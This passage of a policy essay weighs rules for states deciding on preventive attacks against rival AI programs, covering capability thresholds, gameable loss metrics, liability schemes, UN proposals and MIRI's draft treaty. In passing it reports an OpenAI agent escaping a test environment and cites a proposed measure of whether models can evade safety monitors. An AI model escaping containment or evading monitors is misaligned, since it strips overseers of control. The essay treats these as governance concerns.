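Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, argued in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes the plan's two principles: the limits can loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer has to show that it has adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would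 check compliance, or what would happen to a company that cheated.

An accuser would want to fill in those details. A country already past a limit might propose that limit for everyone else and ask to keep what it has.

Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures behind Kaplan's objection that loss leaves out what models learn after pretraining:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
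|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

Even with perfect measurement, a limit at 0.89 would have produced both a false alarm and a miss, because it would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable.

Kaplan also thinks the number is easy to game. The Chinese news article *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that he wrote that a developer could change its training, at almost no cost, to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. He also warned that limiting only pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend.

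Mowshowitz is more favorable, calling loss a good candidate for one measure among several. But he notes that companies split text differently and use different data, so their scores aren't directly comparable. An accuser could exploit this by plotting a rival's score on the same chart as its own. Mowshowitz also points out that OpenAI's curve barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit on loss would have missed nearly all the progress in that time. Ivanov estimates that a cap could at most halve the speed of AI progress, and isn't sure that even this applies to the leading closed models.

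Kaplan proposed tracking three things along with loss: how capable a model is after all its training, whether it can evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This would make it harder for a developer to cheat, but a trigger also needs a rule for combining the measures. Suppose each one independently flags 90 percent of dangerous programs and 10 percent of harmless ones. If one flag is enough, the trigger catches almost every dangerous program but also 27 percent of harmless ones. If all three are required, it almost never catches a harmless program but misses 27 percent of dangerous ones. An opportunist would argue for the first rule, and so might someone who was very frightened.

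A threshold rule's resistance to abuse depends as much on who takes the measurements as on what they measure. If both sides trusted outside evaluators, such as those Anthropic plans to let in, an accuser would no longer control the evidence. It could still reject a favorable result, but attacking would then break an agreement, and other governments could see the breach.

### A standard the accuser accepts against itself

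An accuser could be required to state its rule in general terms and accept that others may apply it to the accuser's own program. This requirement changes how a government counts harm. In the example, the attack does 500 units of ordinary harm and an expected 500 units of harm from nuclear war. If only 100 units of the ordinary harm and half of the nuclear harm fall on the attacker's side, a selfish government counts 350 units of harm against a benefit of 5,000. Its threshold is then 7 percent, so the 10 percent file is enough for it to attack.

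A government that could just as easily be the target of a preventive attack as the attacker has to count the harm to both sides, because on average it will bear both. Its threshold for attacking rises to 20 percent, and the evidence in the file does not meet it.

An opportunistic state's best response is to describe its target in terms that can't apply to itself. For example, it might say that force is allowed against "a dictatorship that trains powerful models without independent auditors". Some of these conditions may identify real dangers, since an unaccountable government could well be more reckless. Other states would therefore have to ask whether the accuser can explain why each condition makes the disaster more likely.

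A powerful country can also agree to be bound by a standard because it knows nobody would dare to enforce it. Restraint that requires sacrifice is better evidence of good faith. OpenAI says it paused work on its most capable models in September 2026 after one of its agents escaped a test environment, and Faisal reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks in November. A government that stopped its own program before threatening a rival's would give up what an opportunist wants to protect.

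A government that must let others apply its threshold against it has good reason to choose a high one, but it may still choose a low one. If two governments accepted the same low threshold, each would have permission to attack the other.

### The rules compared

The table applies each rule to the 1,000 suspects after two inspections. In the last column, an opportunist changes an input that it controls under that rule.

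| Rule | Real programs missed | Innocent suspects attacked, honest use | Innocent suspects attacked by an opportunist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack above a 1% floor | 1% | 19% | 100%, by raising the prior to 50% |
| Expected cost, 22% threshold | 19% | 1% | 19%, by tripling the harm |
| Strict imminence | 100% | 0% | 0%, unless a "last chance" counts |
| Two positive findings out of two | 19% | 1% | 10%, by counting one finding twice |
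| Agreed trigger | Depends on the trigger | Depends on the trigger | No more, if others take the measurements |
| Standard accepted against itself, 20% threshold | 19% | 1% | 19%, by exempting itself |

Three of the rules have the same error rates when governments apply them honestly. When a government cheats, the rule that requires two findings does best, because the government has to tamper with evidence instead of just announcing a larger number.

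Requiring an attack to pass several rules at once restricts a sincere government less than it might seem to. In this example, a sincere government that already needs two positive findings would attack the same 90 suspects if it also had to pass the expected-cost test, while an opportunist would have to get around both rules. In other cases, a stricter cost test could stop some attacks that the evidence alone would allow.

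### Letting other states decide

All six rules still let the accuser judge its own case. In December 2004, a UN High-level Panel recommended taking that power away for threats that aren't imminent. Secretary-General Kofi Annan had appointed the panel's sixteen former officials and diplomats after the invasion of Iraq. The panel said a state with good evidence for preventive action should present that evidence to the Security Council, which could authorize an attack. It opposed letting states act alone, arguing that "allowing one to so act is to allow all".

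The panel also listed five questions for the Council: how serious the threat is, whether averting it is the main purpose of the attack, whether other options would fail, whether the force is the minimum necessary, and whether acting would do less harm than not acting. The question about purpose directly addresses pretexts. Governments meeting at the UN in 2005 did not adopt the list.

For AI, the obvious objection to requiring Security Council permission is that the United States and China are both permanent members with vetoes, so neither could get permission to attack the other. In the example, the rule therefore has the same error rates as strict imminence. Permission to attack a country without a veto or a powerful ally would be easier to get, whether or not that country was more dangerous.

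Delay is another problem. In 2002 the Security Council took eight weeks to agree on the resolution that sent inspectors back to Iraq, and that resolution didn't authorize war. If AI systems were rapidly improving themselves, eight weeks could be most of the time available to respond. A sincere accuser would have reason to fear this delay, but an opportunist would complain about it too.

The political scientist Michael Doyle tried to leave room for action when the Council is deadlocked. In *Striking First* (2008), he proposed judging preventive action by four standards: lethality, likelihood, legitimacy and legality. Lethality and likelihood are the harm and probability of the earlier formulas, and an accuser can inflate either. Legitimacy includes proportionality, necessity and careful deliberation, and legality includes whether the target has been breaking the law. Outsiders can check legitimacy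 and legality more easily, which improves on Yoo's proposal. But a country that is training a large model breaks no international law, so an accuser would have to rely on lethality and likelihood.

The lawyer Harold Koh, who commented on Doyle's argument in the same book, preferred a flat ban on preventive war by a single state. Under a ban, an opportunist cannot justify an attack by calculating that the threat meets a threshold. If a state really faced a catastrophe that only an attack could stop, it would have to break the law and ask others to excuse it afterwards.

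### Making the accuser pay for mistakes

*The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), by the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane, would also hold states liable for their decisions about preventive war. A state that proposed such a war would first sign a contract with a diverse group of states. It would present its evidence to the Security Council and agree to let an impartial body judge the case after the attack. If its claims turned out to be wrong or its force excessive, it would face sanctions. States that opposed a justified attack could also face sanctions. If the Council blocked the proposal, the state could take it to a coalition of democratic states, which would have its own procedures for holding that state to account.

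Liability works differently from a threshold because its effect depends on what the accuser privately believes. Suppose an opportunist knows that its target is innocent and expects an attack to bring gains of 1,500 units and losses of 1,000. Its expected net gain is 500, however frightening its public estimates are. If attacking an innocent target carries a 600-unit penalty, the opportunist expects to lose 100, and exaggerating the threat doesn't change that.

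A sincere government is less certain that it will have to pay. If B is the harm an attack prevents when the threat is real, C the cost of the attack and F the penalty, the attack is worthwhile when

p × B > C + (1 − p) × F.

With B at 5,000, C at 1,000 and F at 600, the threshold rises from 20 percent to about 29 percent. A government whose two positive findings give it a 90 percent chance of being right would still act. The sanctions on states that wrongly block an attack should also make them more careful about using a veto to protect a friend.

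The penalty is hard to collect. In *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force*, accountability requires that those who judge have information and can impose sanctions. An attack on an AI program threatens both conditions. Investigators who arrive after the bombing will find damaged chips and researchers who have strong reasons to call their work harmless. Wilmshurst's objection to judging preventive attacks afterwards applies here in full. If reviewers can reach a verdict only half the time, the expected penalty falls to 300, and the opportunist again gains by attacking unless the reviewers double the fine.

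Permanent members of the Security Council can also block sanctions against themselves. In October 1986 the United States vetoed a resolution calling for compliance with the International Court of Justice's judgment against it in the Nicaragua case. A coalition of democracies could avoid a Chinese or Russian veto, but its members might share the accuser's fears and commercial interests, and China probably wouldn't accept the coalition's verdict as impartial. Such a coalition might still refuse some American requests, since France and Germany opposed the invasion of Iraq.

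In *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, Buchanan and Keohane later considered supplementing the Council with arrangements that states commit to beforehand. The philosopher Steven Lee, in *Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005), disputes their claim that preventive force can sometimes be justified. Banta (2018) calls Buchanan and Keohane's proposal and Doyle's the most sophisticated attempts to reconcile preventive war with the equal moral worth of all people, but criticizes both.

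### MIRI's draft agreement

The fullest attempt to combine agreed triggers with shared decisions about AI comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the text of a possible treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 operations and required approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored site.

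These triggers are much easier to state than "close to superintelligence". Sixteen H100s running at 40 percent of their rated speed would take nearly five years to perform 10^24 operations, so a small hidden cluster would pose little danger at first. The accuser wouldn't have to estimate the harm and would be subject to the same limits.

But the triggers don't measure danger well. Scher and colleagues note that some military and intelligence data centers may exceed the 16-chip limit for purposes unrelated to AI. They would allow less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, but admit that this could look unfair. The triggers will also miss more dangerous training over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take only 10^22 in a little over four years,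 and a country could then train it without seeking approval. They therefore also want to restrict research that would make training more efficient, though such research is harder to count than chips.

The most useful idea in the chip-inspection proposal is to make the first response mild. If inspectors can't be sure what a group of chips is doing, the owner has to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. The coalition might also be able to disable chips remotely. The shutdown rule puts the burden of proof on the accused, as the Bush administration did with Saddam Hussein, but the penalty for failing to meet it is an idle data center. A low threshold is reasonable when the response does so little harm and a false alarm can be reversed by turning the power back on.

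The draft's plan for enforcement against a country that refuses is less original. States would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then turn to other means "to disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. Article XII makes force a last resort and provides for review to prevent abuse. Those conditions are sensible, but an accuser can claim that sanctions have failed, and who does the reviewing will matter more than the procedure.

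The draft would give the main decisions to an Executive Council that starts with two members, the United States and China. If each could block the other, the council would deadlock when one accused the other, which is the accusation most likely to lead to nuclear war. If they agreed, they could act against anyone else, and both would have an interest in keeping other countries from catching up. A country outside the agreement that built its own AI chips would have no seat from which to object. More members would protect such countries better but slow decisions, and Scher and colleagues kept the council small so that it could respond quickly.

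They don't expect governments to sign soon, since neither Washington nor Beijing is worried enough, but they argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction should change that. A 10 percent chance is a very strong reason to accept inspections and limits that apply to everyone. An accuser could also cite it to justify bombing a country that had refused to sign, but would then need to show that its suspicion of that country rested on better than mixed evidence.
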